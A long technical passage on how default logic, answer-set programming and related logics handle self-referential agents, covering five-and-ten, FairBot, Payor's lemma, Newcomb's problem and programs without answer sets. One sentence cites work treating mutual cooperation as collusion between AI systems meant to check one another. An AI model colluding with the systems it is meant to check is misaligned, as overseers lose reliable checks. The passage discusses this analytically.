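- If the agent guesses f, its guess also contains P, which blocks the second default. The first default requires it to derive P, and the payoffs alone do not yield P. The guess fails.
- If the agent guesses ¬f, the second default applies and returns ¬f. The first still does not apply, so the guess passes.
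- If the guess contains neither, the second default adds ¬f, and the guess fails.

The only extension has the agent take ten.

**Answer sets.** With an atom c for the condition P, the program is:

- c ← five
- five ← c
- ten ← not c

Under the first rule, taking five makes P true. Any guess that contains c deletes the third rule and leaves a loop from which nothing follows. Any guess without c turns the third rule into the fact "ten". The only answer set is therefore {ten}.

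Under the well-founded semantics, both worlds start undecided. The agent assumes ignorance by marking the world where it takes ten as possible. Lf is then false, so f ↔ Lf is true in that world, and the mark stays. In the world where the agent takes five, f ↔ Lf is now false, so the agent rules that world out and takes ten. It could not have started by marking only the world where it takes five as possible, because Lf would remain undecided and it would have to withdraw the mark.

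### Two programs that wait for each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent has exactly the same code, so two CliqueBots with trivial differences defect against each other. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because PA proves only true sentences.

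Let a mean that one FairBot cooperates and b that the other does. Their programs give a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, and PA can reason as follows:

1. □b → a and □a → b, from the two programs
2. □(a ∧ b) → □a ∧ □b, since a proof of both gives a proof of each
3. □(a ∧ b) → a ∧ b, from lines 1 and 2
4. a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem

Slepnev found this result first. The proof works even if the two programs have different code and use different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose theory includes "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose theory includes "PA is consistent", because both theories contain PA, which is strong enough for the proof.

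For the other logics, suppose both programs reason from the same premises, a ↔ Lb and b ↔ La. In Moore's logic, both programs cooperate in one belief set and both defect in another. A set in which only one cooperates fails, because believing a makes La true, which yields b. A grounded agent would have to derive b before a and a before b, so it can derive neither, and both programs defect.

| | Five-and-ten agent | Two FairBots |
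|---|---|---|
| GL | takes five, gets 5 | both cooperate, 2 each |
| Moore | one belief set for each action | one belief set for mutual cooperation, one for mutual defection |
| Default logic, answer sets, well-founded semantics | takes ten, gets 10 | both defect, 1 each |

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version of FairBot that searches only through proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, it cooperates with a copy of itself, because the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof avoids an endless chain of proofs about proofs. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what it does against its copy. After about five minutes of discussion, some 95% guessed the grounded answer, that it defects, usually because they imagined such a chain.

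Groundedness permits some cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates if it derives "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it plays against a copy of itself. The facts then include a ↔ b, because the same code produces both actions. The condition follows from this fact alone, so default logic has one extension, in which both cooperate. But the agent needs to know in advance that the two actions match, and it may not know this when its opponent runs different code.

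### The same argument for mutual defection

Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two such programs both defect, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot and never exploits its opponent. This follows from Löb's theorem, because the programs satisfy FairBot's equations when a and b stand for defection instead of cooperation. Grounded agents with the same program, however, both cooperate.

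Löb's theorem therefore leads the program to whichever action it takes after finding a proof, and groundedness leads it to the default action, regardless of which action is better. We can reverse the five-and-ten result in the same way, by making five the default and having the agent take ten only if it derives that ten yields 10 and five yields 0. Given the payoffs, this condition is equivalent to taking ten. The agent that uses PA now takes ten, and the grounded agents take five.

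A designer who uses a grounded logic could try to secure cooperation by making it the default, but the agent may then cooperate with a defector it failed to identify. If the generous program can read proofs of at most ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot errs in the safer direction, since it defects whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates.

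Self-support is also easy to miss. Critch and colleagues define a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they ask what happens when it plays a program that always cooperates, and they answer that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses Löb's theorem to show that the first program instead defects if its proof-search limit is high enough. Since the opponent never defects, the conditional is equivalent to "I do not cooperate", so the program defects exactly if it proves that it defects. As in the five-and-ten problem, it acts on a spurious proof. Requiring groundedness would give the original answer of mutual cooperation.

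### Whether a designer can choose groundedness

One could object that a designer has no choice. If a program's code makes f equivalent to □f, then PA proves f, and a thorough search will find the proof, even if the designer thinks that beliefs should not support themselves. Using a stronger theory does not help, because Löb's theorem also holds for the usual extensions of PA.

This is correct for a program whose action depends on what PA proves, but a designer can make the action depend on something else. Suppose the program runs an answer-set solver on the three rules above and does what the solver returns. The solver returns {ten} after a short calculation, and PA can prove this by checking the calculation. Löb's theorem requires a proof of □f → f, which we can no longer get from the code because it does not mention □f. So a designer can choose groundedness by choosing what counts as a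 derivation.

This choice limits how the agent can reason. In Löb's proof, the reasoner uses □A → A as a premise to work out what would follow if a sentence were provable. A default such as "P : / f" is a rule of inference, not a sentence. The agent can use it once it has derived P, but it cannot suppose that it has derived P and work out what it would then do, just as it could not reason by cases about Boris's hair. It therefore cannot derive further rules from its defaults.

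The designer also has to restrict what the agent can express. In Moore's logic, adding b ↔ (Lb → p), the sentence from Löb's proof, to the self-supporting rule Lp → p leaves only the belief set with p. Under Reiter's test, the same two premises have no belief set at all:

- If the guess contains b, the agent could derive b only from p. It could derive p only from Lp, or from b and Lb together. Nothing gets it started.
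- If the guess does not contain b, then Lb is false, so Lb → p is true and the agent derives b after all.

Under well-founded semantics, the agent had settled that it does not derive p, but the new sentence leaves that undecided again. The diagonal lemma guarantees that arithmetic contains such sentences. A logic that is grounded in a simple language may therefore give no usable answer once the agent can talk about its own sentences.

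Finally, when a grounded agent does not derive a statement, no proof establishes that it doesn't. Reiter's agent takes ten because ¬P is consistent with its finished guess, not because it has derived "I do not derive P" from the facts.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof in PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥ that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

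PrudentBot needs a theory stronger than PA because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without also proving its own consistency. A default-logic agent could assume that no such proof exists and check the assumption against its finished belief set. But this would not supply the proof that a partner like FairBot must find before it cooperates.

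### Telling useful self-support from harmful

The same equation describes FairBot's success and the five-and-ten agent's loss of five dollars, so we cannot use its logical form to decide which conclusions should support themselves. We might instead look at how the conclusion is true. This test can detect misleading conditionals, but not bad outcomes that both programs correctly predict. The five-and-ten agent relies on a spurious proof, while each FairBot relies on "my opponent cooperates", which is plainly true. But when two of the generous programs defect against each other, each relies on "my opponent defects", which is just as plainly true.

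A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) proposes judging □x → x by whether x is good. An agent for which □x → x holds brings x about if it comes to believe x. This is a way of endorsing x if x is good, but "harmful fatalism" if x is bad. On this view, a designer should build in □x → x only for good outcomes.

The proposal gives the right verdict in every case above, but applying it requires someone to have already compared the outcomes. FairBot's designer knew that mutual cooperation was better than mutual defection. The five-and-ten agent was looking for P in order to compare its outcomes, so it could not use that comparison to decide which proofs to trust. The verdict also depends on whose interests count. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* treats mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, and in that case the self-fulfilling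 proof is harmful.

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, looked for a better way to reach cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor. The lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes a group as trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that a proof of cooperation would be enough to make everyone cooperate. Each member then follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the group is trustworthy". The proof of the lemma is short:

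1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two conditions on provability
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first condition
6. x, from lines 3 and 5

Unlike Löb's proof, this one needs neither the self-referential sentence nor the principle that provable sentences are provably provable. Critch estimates that it makes proofs of group cooperation about three times shorter.

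The lemma does not distinguish useful self-support from harmful self-support, since it holds equally if x means "everyone defects". In GL, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the group's members cooperate in exactly the cases where they could have proved cooperation directly.

The main difference is in how the agent reasons. In a related two-player program, A ↔ □(□A → B), the agent supposes that it provably cooperates and checks whether its opponent would then cooperate too. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes this kind of step as cutting the loop. According to a comment on Critch's post, the appeal is that agents should see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it, and Löb's proof is a poor model of such a choice.

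Another reader of the post considered whether the group's rule could make a member cooperate for no good reason. This would happen if the member could prove that x has no proof, since □x → x would then hold trivially. The reader found that no member can prove this, because PA cannot prove that any sentence has no proof.

An agent with negative introspection lacks this protection. Every belief set in Moore's logic contains Lx → x, so the condition L(Lx → x) is always true. If we replace □ with L in the group's rule, Moore's agent cooperates with everyone, including a program that always defects. In default logic, a designer cannot write the condition as a prerequisite, because the parts of a default do not contain L. Payor's lemma is therefore not an easy way to add cooperation to these logics, even though its proof uses only principles that Moore's L also satisfies.

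Researchers are interested in Payor's lemma mainly because it might work for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why Löb's theorem does not work for them. An agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate without believing x, for instance because it thinks x is very unlikely. The post adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on exactly which theory each participant uses, especially in general decision procedures.

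*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that the lemma is better suited to such agents because its proof assumes less. The question remains open, and in May 2026 the reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as only a possibility. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that the group's rule assumes a known game in which "cooperation" already has a meaning. The post tries to turn the rule into a general procedure for choosing actions, but does not find one that works with probabilities.

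## Which belief set to act on when there are several

Even a logic that rules out self-supporting beliefs can leave an agent with several belief sets. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Most Quakers are doves, most Republicans are hawks, and nobody is both. If an agent turns the two generalizations into normal defaults, it has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a dove and one in which he is a hawk.

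The agent has the same problem about its own action with the two-way pair. Suppose the left-hand door (p) yields 10, the right-hand door (q) yields 5, and the agent cannot take both. The rules ¬Lq → p and ¬Lp → q again give two extensions, one in which the agent takes the left-hand door and one in which it takes the right-hand door. We would expect the agent to prefer the left-hand door, but the definition of an extension does not depend on payoffs.

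### Picking one set or keeping what all sets share

A credulous reasoner picks one belief set and accepts everything in it, while a skeptical reasoner accepts only what all the belief sets share. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) considers it sensible to pick an arbitrary set and thinks people often do so. But he finds it hard to define what follows from a theory this way, since different reasoners, or the same reasoner at different times, could pick different sets.

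Brewka and colleagues use "credulous" for the policy of accepting every sentence that occurs in at least one set. A credulous reasoner accepts that Nixon is a dove and accepts that he is not, but it does not accept the conjunction, because no set contains it. At the doors, it concludes that it takes the left one and that it takes the right one. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty gives a more reasonable practical reading, in which the agent ought to do whatever some extension contains. The agent then ought to take the left door and also ought to take the right door, which describes its conflict correctly but does not resolve it.

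The skeptic has the opposite problem, because it concludes only what both extensions contain. They share "p or q", "not both p and q" and "I get 10 or 5", but neither p nor q. If the skeptic acts only on what it concludes, it takes neither door and gets nothing, which makes its conclusion "p or q" false.

Sometimes an agent can act on knowing that one of two belief sets is right, without knowing which. In Horty's main example, you want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose it unless you inherit half a million dollars within six weeks. Your parents are both dying, and each has that sum to leave. Your brother writes that you will inherit your mother's money and he will inherit your father's. Your sister writes that you will inherit your father's money and she will inherit your mother's. Both siblings have always been reliable. If you treat their statements as defaults, there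 are two extensions, and you inherit half a million in each. Skeptical reasoning in default logic therefore supports paying the deposit.

Horty rejects this conclusion, as did most people he asked. At least one of the siblings is wrong, so both may be, and you may inherit nothing. One objection is that the answer depends on the stakes, since many people would risk a deposit of one dollar. Horty replies that a logic would then have to grade conclusions by how well the premises support them, instead of only determining which ones follow. The doors differ from the yacht because the agent itself can make sure that "p or q" is true, but only by picking one of the sets, which a purely skeptical agent never does.

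### Ignorance or a list of options

The Nixon example supports the view of Denecker and colleagues that ignorance belongs inside a single belief set. At least one of the defaults must be wrong about him, and both may be, since some people are neither hawks nor doves. Denecker and colleagues compare choosing between the defaults to tossing a coin. They recommend that a programmer who creates such a conflict by accident study the extensions and then add conditions to the defaults to resolve it.

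In answer-set planning, programs are meant to have several answer sets, because each one is a plan. The programmer describes the initial situation, the possible actions and the goal. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a suitcase that unlocks when both latches are up. One latch is already up, and the agent holds the key to the other. If the program allows one step, its only answer set has the agent open the second latch. If it allows two steps, there are more answer sets, including one in which the agent first fetches a key it does not need. A theorem in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* guarantees that every plan that reaches the goal within the permitted length has a corresponding answer set, and that every answer set contains such a plan.

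These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of sentences. Whether Nixon was a dove does not depend on what the agent concludes, so an agent that picks an extension claims to know something it does not. But there is no such fact about the suitcase until the agent acts, and the agent makes an answer set true by choosing the corresponding plan and carrying it out.

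### Priorities, weights and search order

A designer can rank the defaults so that the stronger one wins. Horty calls a default binding if it meets three conditions:

- Its prerequisite holds.
- The agent's conclusions do not contradict it.
- No stronger default whose prerequisite holds supports the opposite conclusion.

The agent then looks for a set of defaults that contains exactly the defaults that are binding when it uses that set. Suppose that it ranks "Quakers are pacifists" above "Republicans are not pacifists":

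| Defaults the agent uses | Defaults that are then binding | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| none | Quaker | no |
| Quaker | Quaker | yes |
| Republican | none | no |
| both | none | no |

Without the ranking, the Republican default alone would also match. Horty must require groundedness separately; otherwise the default "A : A / A" would be binding merely because the agent uses it.

The agent can also derive the ranking. In Horty's extended version of the example, one default ranks the Quaker default higher, another ranks the Republican default higher, and a third ranks the first of these two opinions above the second. The only result is that Nixon is a pacifist. But a ranking can eliminate every extension, as happens when the agent has a weak default for concluding A and a stronger one for concluding ¬A from A.

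For the doors, the designer could rank ": p / p" above ": q / q", but would have to know in advance which door is better. With optimization, the designer only states what each outcome is worth. Answer-set programmers use weak constraints for this, which add a cost to an answer set instead of excluding it:

- p ← not q
- q ← not p
- ← q [5]

The last line adds a penalty of 5 to any answer set that contains q, because the right-hand door pays 5 less. The solver returns the answer set with the lowest penalty, {p}. An ordinary constraint "← q" would give the same result here. But if someone blocks the left-hand door and we add "← p", the program with the ordinary constraint has no answer set, whereas the program with the weak constraint still has {q}. Programmers can also assign penalties to levels, so that less important penalties only break ties.

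A third method is to test candidates in a fixed order and stop at the first one that is a belief set. An agent that tests {p} before {q} takes the left-hand door. This method takes little computation and is predictable, but the outcome depends on the chosen order. If the order runs from the highest payoff to the lowest, the agent also gets the best payoff, as in modal UDT's search through outcomes.

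### Newcomb's problem as a choice between answer sets

Selecting an answer set by payoff avoids the spurious proofs that can mislead an agent when it compares actions by proof. Those proofs rely on conditionals that are true only because the agent does something else, whereas in the answer set where the agent takes the left-hand door, it gets 10 because it takes that door. But an answer set can contain facts other than the agent's action, and selecting by payoff selects those facts too.

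Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in one box and a prediction that decides whether the second holds $1,000,000, shows why this matters. We can write the two actions as a two-way pair and let the prediction follow the action:

- one-box ← not two-box
- two-box ← not one-box
- full ← one-box

The program has two answer sets. In {one-box, full} the agent gets $1,000,000, and in {two-box} it gets $1,000. An agent that selects the better set takes one box. This matches an argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick, restated in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen it and left the second box empty.

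A causal decision theorist would object to the third rule. As *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes the problem, the predictor has already filled the box, or left it empty, when the agent chooses. The agent's action cannot change what is inside, so the theorist would give the contents a two-way pair of their own:

- full ← not empty
- empty ← not full

With these rules in place of "full ← one-box", there are four answer sets:

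| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, which is the causal argument for doing so. An agent that selects the best answer set also takes both boxes, but for a bad reason. It selects the set that pays $1,001,000 and so assumes that the box is full.

If we add constraints that exclude a wrong prediction, only the belief sets in which the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 remain, and the agent takes one box again. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) uses the same idea with probabilities. It draws the prediction and the choice independently and keeps only the cases where they agree.

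The answer thus depends on how we formalize the problem, not on the rule for selecting a belief set. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the difference using possible worlds. Either the past is the same in every world the agent could choose, or the prediction is correct in every such world. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) likewise finds that the two recommendations correspond to two formal decompositions of the game.

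The right version depends on the predictor. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, the rule "full ← one-box" follows from the code and holds whichever action the agent selects. If it relies on a habit that one-boxers usually have, the rule only summarizes a correlation, which may not hold for an agent that deliberately breaks its habits.

### Wishful thinking

Suppose an agent chooses among Moore's expansions by expected payoff. It accepts the premise "if I believe the bridge holds, it holds". It crosses if it believes the bridge holds and otherwise takes a detour. Crossing safely is worth 10, the detour 5, and falling into the river −100. The theory has two expansions. In one, the agent believes the bridge holds and expects 10. In the other, it has no opinion and expects 5. It therefore adopts the belief and crosses.

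This is wishful thinking, because the agent believes the bridge holds only because it would be better off if it did. If the bridge is rotten, the premise becomes false once the agent adopts the belief, so Moore's soundness theorem does not guarantee that the belief is true. Nothing connects the bridge's condition to the agent's belief, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor connects the contents of the box to the action.

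Default logic accepts only the belief set that leaves open whether the bridge holds, so the agent takes the detour. But groundedness does not always prevent wishful thinking. The rules "holds ← not rotten" and "rotten ← not holds" have two answer sets, both grounded, and an agent that chooses between them by payoff still assumes that the bridge holds.

Brewka, in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction*, analyzes this mistake with an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has put five fresh eggs into an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it directly, break it into a cup first to check it, or throw it away. With three actions and two possible states of the egg, there are six answer sets. Brewka assigns a penalty of 1 for washing the cup, 5 for an omelette with five eggs instead of six, and 50 for no omelette:

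| Action | Egg fresh | Egg rotten | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it directly | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Use a cup | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the best single answer set, the cook adds the egg directly and finds it fresh. To avoid this optimism, Brewka separates the atoms the agent decides from those that describe the world, and compares actions instead of answer sets. A pessimist compares worst cases and throws the egg away, while an agent that compares averages uses the cup.

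The average treats both states as equally likely because answer sets do not include probabilities. Brewka notes that the program cannot express that a fresh egg is more probable than a rotten one. With these penalties, adding the egg directly is best only if the probability that it is fresh is above 44/45, or about 98%.

Ranking beliefs above desires is another defense, but an incomplete one. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010) represents both as defaults. A hiker believes that it will rain and that rain will make them wet, but wants to stay dry. If the two kinds of default had equal rank, the hiker could conclude that they will stay dry, so Thomason gives beliefs priority in every conflict.

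The ranking does not help when no belief conflicts with a desire. Suppose you would like decaf coffee and believe that if you have decaf, it must be available, but you know nothing else about what the café serves. Thomason's logic gives only one extension, in which you have decaf and it is available. You therefore conclude that the café serves decaf from the fact that you want it.

### How to write a free choice

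These mistakes all come from letting the agent select something that it does not control. In the coffee example, you control whether you order decaf but not whether the café has it. A designer can avoid such mistakes as follows:

1. Use a two-way pair or choice rules for the agent's possible actions.
2. Write the consequences of each action as ordinary rules. Include a prediction among them only if it would match whichever action the agent selects.
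3. Represent unknown facts separately, and consider every state they allow for each action.
4. Compare the actions by their worst or average results, or by probabilities if they are available, and carry out the best one.

The bridge example shows why actions need different rules from facts. A choice rule for p works like Moore's premise Lp → p, since both let the agent either accept p or leave it out. This is harmless when p is the agent's own action, because the agent does whatever it concludes it does, but when p means that the bridge holds, the same rule lets the agent believe this without evidence.

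### When two agents pick different sets

Suppose two robots are carrying a table and have to use the same door. They run the same program, which has one answer set where both go left and another where both go right. The sets are equally good, but one robot's solver returns the first and the other's returns the second. Each robot then has a false belief about the other, and they pull the table in opposite directions. Skeptical reasoning would give both robots the same conclusions, but neither would move.

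Selecting a belief set by payoff helps if one set is best for both agents and both use this method. In Moore's logic, two FairBots have one belief set in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. If both select by payoff, they cooperate and get 2 each. If only one does and the other picks the set with mutual defection, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3. The premises a ↔ Lb and b ↔ La use one L for both programs, which assumes that the programs have the same beliefs. This assumption is false when they pick different sets. GL does not have this problem, because its equations have only one solution.

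A shared search order can break ties, but only if the agents describe the situation in the same way. Suppose two robots have to use different doors. If both first test the answer set in which robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, they succeed. If each robot's program instead refers to "me" and "the other robot", and both first test "I go left and the other robot goes right", they both go left and collide.

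## What an agent does when no belief set is acceptable

An agent with several acceptable belief sets can at least pick one, but an agent whose rules include the self-defeating rule ¬Lp → p may have none. A predictor can also leave an agent with no acceptable belief set, even when none of the agent's rules looks faulty.

Suppose a seller offers the agent a sealed box for $1. Beforehand, the seller reads the agent's conclusions and puts $3 in the box unless they include the conclusion that the agent buys it. The agent knows this, and its policy is to buy the box if it is full:

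- full ← not buy
- buy ← full

If the agent guesses that it does not buy the box, the box is full, so it buys. If it guesses that it buys, the box is empty and it has no reason to buy. Each guess leads to the opposite result, so the program has no answer set, and there is no belief set in Moore's or Reiter's logic either. Combining the two rules gives the self-defeating rule buy ← not buy.

The example simplifies the "adversarial offer" that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) used against causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In their version, the seller puts $3 in each of two boxes that she predicts the buyer will not buy. She predicts at most one purchase, so at least one box is full, and a causal reasoner must give some box at least a one-half probability of being full. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it and usually finds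 it empty. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the buyer immediately regrets any choice, even buying nothing, and asks whether such a predictor could exist. A seller who only reads the buyer's finished conclusions needs no special powers, but when no belief set is acceptable, the buyer has no finished conclusions for her to read.

### How one rule removes every conclusion

Suppose the agent must also choose a door and has the default ": left / left". This default alone gives one extension, in which the agent takes the left-hand door. If we add ": ¬buy / buy", there is no extension. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* shows this with an example of the same form. A belief set must pass the test for all the rules at once, and no set passes it for the rule about the box, whatever the set contains about doors.

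An agent that picks one belief set has none to pick, so it chooses no door. An agent that accepts whatever all belief sets share gets no guidance either, because when there are no belief sets, every sentence trivially belongs to all of them, including "I take the left-hand door" and its negation.

A single instance of a general rule can leave an agent with no acceptable belief set. Amendola, Eiter and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-Equilibrium Models for Paracoherent Answer Set Programs*, use the example of Bertrand Russell's barber, here called Joe, who shaves everyone who does not shave himself. The rule implies that Joe shaves Paul, but when applied to Joe it becomes "Joe shaves himself if he does not shave himself". The program then has no answer set, so the agent can no longer conclude that Joe shaves Paul, or even rely on the stated fact that Paul is a man.

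### Odd cycles

A program's dependency graph shows where this can happen. Each atom is a point, and an arrow runs from a to b if a occurs in a condition of a rule for b. The arrow is negative if the condition is "not a" and positive otherwise. A cycle is odd if it has an odd number of negative arrows and even otherwise. The rules about the box form an odd cycle, with one negative arrow. The self-supporting rule p ← p and the two-way pair form even cycles, with zero and two negative arrows respectively.

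Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬*, prove that a finite program without odd cycles has at least one answer set. (The theorem assumes that every rule has a head, so it does not cover constraints.)

A single "not" can make the difference. A patrol robot waits unless it derives an alarm, and searches the building unless it derives that it waits:

- wait ← not alarm
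- search ← not wait

The third rule could be "alarm ← search", where searching sets off the alarm, or "alarm ← not search", where the alarm sounds unless the robot searches.

| Guess | Result with alarm ← search | Result with alarm ← not search |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | wait, search, alarm | wait, search, alarm |
| wait | wait | wait, alarm |
| search | wait, search, alarm | wait, search |
| alarm | search, alarm | search, alarm |
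| wait, search | wait | wait |
| wait, alarm | nothing | alarm |
| search, alarm | search, alarm | search |
| wait, search, alarm | nothing | nothing |

With "alarm ← search", the cycle has two negative arrows, and two guesses, {wait} and {search, alarm}, return themselves. Changing the rule to "alarm ← not search" adds a third negative arrow, and then no guess returns itself. If the robot starts with {wait} and takes each result as its next guess, it gets back to {wait} after six steps.

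To prove their theorem, Trinh and colleagues first rewrite the program so that only "not" conditions remain, which preserves the answer sets and creates no odd cycles. They then treat the atoms as switches in a Boolean network, a model biologists use for genes. A switch turns on if the conditions of one of its rules hold, and off otherwise. By a known theorem, if the switches change one at a time and there are no odd cycles, the network cannot get trapped in endless switching. It therefore has a state where nothing changes, which is an answer set. The staged procedure in the first section alternated forever on the two-way pair because it changed both conclusions at once. If the agent changes one at a time, the first conclusion it adds blocks the other.

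Jia-Huai You and Li Yan Yuan claimed a similar result in 1994 for a larger class of programs, including infinite ones. Trinh and colleagues found that nobody had correctly proved it, and the general question is still open. *Graphical Conditions for the Existence, Unicity and Number of Regular Models* (2025) shows that a finite program without even cycles has exactly one regular model, a partial belief set that leaves as little as possible undecided. Such a program has at most one answer set.

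A program with an odd cycle can still have an answer set. If the agent learns that the box is full regardless of what the agent concludes, that fact is an independent reason to buy, and {full, buy} is an answer set. Trinh and colleagues also identify harmless odd cycles in programs that have at most one rule per atom and no cycles made up only of positive arrows. Suppose an atom u on the cycle is also an extra condition for one atom on the cycle, and "not u" is an extra condition for another. Whether u is true or false, one of those two atoms has no applicable rule, so the cycle breaks there. If every odd cycle has such an atom u, the program has an answer set.

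### Rejecting sets on purpose

Answer-set programmers deliberately use constraints to eliminate unwanted answer sets. To place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a program can let each square hold a queen or not, and use constraints to reject every placement with the wrong number of queens or with two that attack each other. This leaves 92 answer sets, one for each solution. For three queens on a three-by-three board, the constraints reject every placement, so the program has no answer set. This is correct because the puzzle has no solution.

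Constraints and self-defeating rules have the same effect, so an agent that finds no answer set cannot tell from that alone whether the task is impossible or a rule is wrong.

Antoniou describes two views. On one, a default such as ": p / ¬p" is nonsense, and a logic that refuses to answer is no more at fault than a programming language is for a faulty program. On the other, a logic should tolerate faults, especially when the information comes from several sources and each piece makes sense by itself. The box example supports the second view, because one rule correctly describes the seller and the other is a reasonable policy. Doing nothing also has consequences, so an agent that has to act cannot treat the lack of an answer as neutral.

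### Łukaszewicz's modified extensions

In 1988 Witold Łukaszewicz changed default logic so that every theory has a belief set. His agent looks ahead before it uses a default:

1. Start with the facts.
2. Find an unused default whose prerequisite the agent has derived and whose justifications are consistent with its conclusions.
3. Use the default only if its conclusion would not contradict its own justifications or those of any default used earlier.
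4. Stop when no remaining default passes this test.

The result is a modified extension. Every Reiter extension is also a modified extension, and adding defaults may enlarge a modified extension but can never eliminate it.

The default ": ¬p / p" is self-defeating because its conclusion p contradicts its justification ¬p, so the agent does not use it and believes only logical truths. A default about doors is unaffected. In the box example, the agent concludes that the box is full because it has not concluded that it buys. It then refuses to conclude that it buys, since this would undermine its reason for concluding that the box is full. Its belief about the box is correct, but it breaks its own policy and forgoes the $3.

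A drawback of Łukaszewicz's approach is that the agent may ignore a default whose conditions hold, merely to protect an earlier assumption. Antoniou gives the example of a Sunday during the holidays. You go fishing on Sundays if you can assume that you do not wake up late, and during the holidays you normally wake up late. In Reiter's logic, the only extension has you wake up late. Łukaszewicz adds a second in which you go fishing, because once you have assumed that you do not wake up late, you can no longer apply the holiday default.

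This is dangerous for the patrol robot with the odd cycle. It now has three modified extensions, one containing "wait", one "search" and one "alarm". In the one with "wait", the robot assumes that there is no alarm and therefore ignores the rule that would let it conclude there is one. Constraints written as self-defeating defaults also stop working, since the agent never uses them. Denecker and colleagues add that this variant and similar ones still capture only a small part of what "most A's are B's" means.

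### Believed but not derived

Well-founded semantics also gives the agent a result, with "buy" and "full" undecided. But the indecision spreads to other rules, so if the agent visits a shop unless it buys the box, the visit is undecided too. Yuan's *Autoepistemic Logic of First Order and Its Expressive Power* also allows undecided beliefs but settles as many questions as possible. Every theory in Yuan's version of autoepistemic logic has such a belief set, which for logic programs corresponds to a regular model. The self-defeating rule still leaves p undecided. But with the two-way pair, the agent can choose p or q, and it draws any conclusion that follows whichever it chooses.

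Paracoherent semantics, designed for programs that lack answer sets because of cycles through "not", instead adds a truth value between false and true. An atom is "believed true" if the agent cannot treat it as false but has not derived it. Amendola and colleagues define semi-equilibrium models, which an agent can find as follows if the program has no disjunctions:

1. Guess a set Y of atoms that satisfies every rule, read as an ordinary conditional.
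2. Form the reduct for Y and compute its least model X.
3. Treat the atoms in X as true, those in Y but not in X as only believed true, and all others as false.
4. Accept the guess if no other guess leaves only some of these merely believed atoms and no new ones.

If X equals Y, nothing is merely believed, and Y is an ordinary answer set. For p ← not p, the set Y must contain p, since otherwise the rule would be false. The reduct with respect to Y contains no rules, so X is empty and p is merely believed. In the barber example, the agent derives that Joe shaves Paul and merely believes that Joe shaves himself.

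Chiaki Sakama and Katsumi Inoue introduced an earlier version, semi-stable models, in 1995. When a rule has a "not" condition and its positive conditions hold, the agent either applies the rule and commits to not deriving the atom after "not", or believes that atom and need not apply the rule. It then minimizes the set of atoms it believes without deriving them. For p ← not p, applying the rule would derive p and break the commitment, so the agent has to believe p without deriving it.

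In a semi-stable model, an agent can believe a rule's condition without believing its conclusion. Given the rules buy ← not buy, pay ← buy, and keep-dollar ← not pay, the agent believes that it buys the box but not that it pays, so it concludes that it keeps its dollar. In the semi-equilibrium model, it also believes that it pays, so it does not draw this conclusion.

Both versions agree with a program's answer sets whenever it has any, and both provide a model whenever the rules are jointly satisfiable as ordinary conditionals. According to *Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), they are the only ones with these properties that also leave as few atoms as possible undefined and ensure that the agent derives every true atom.

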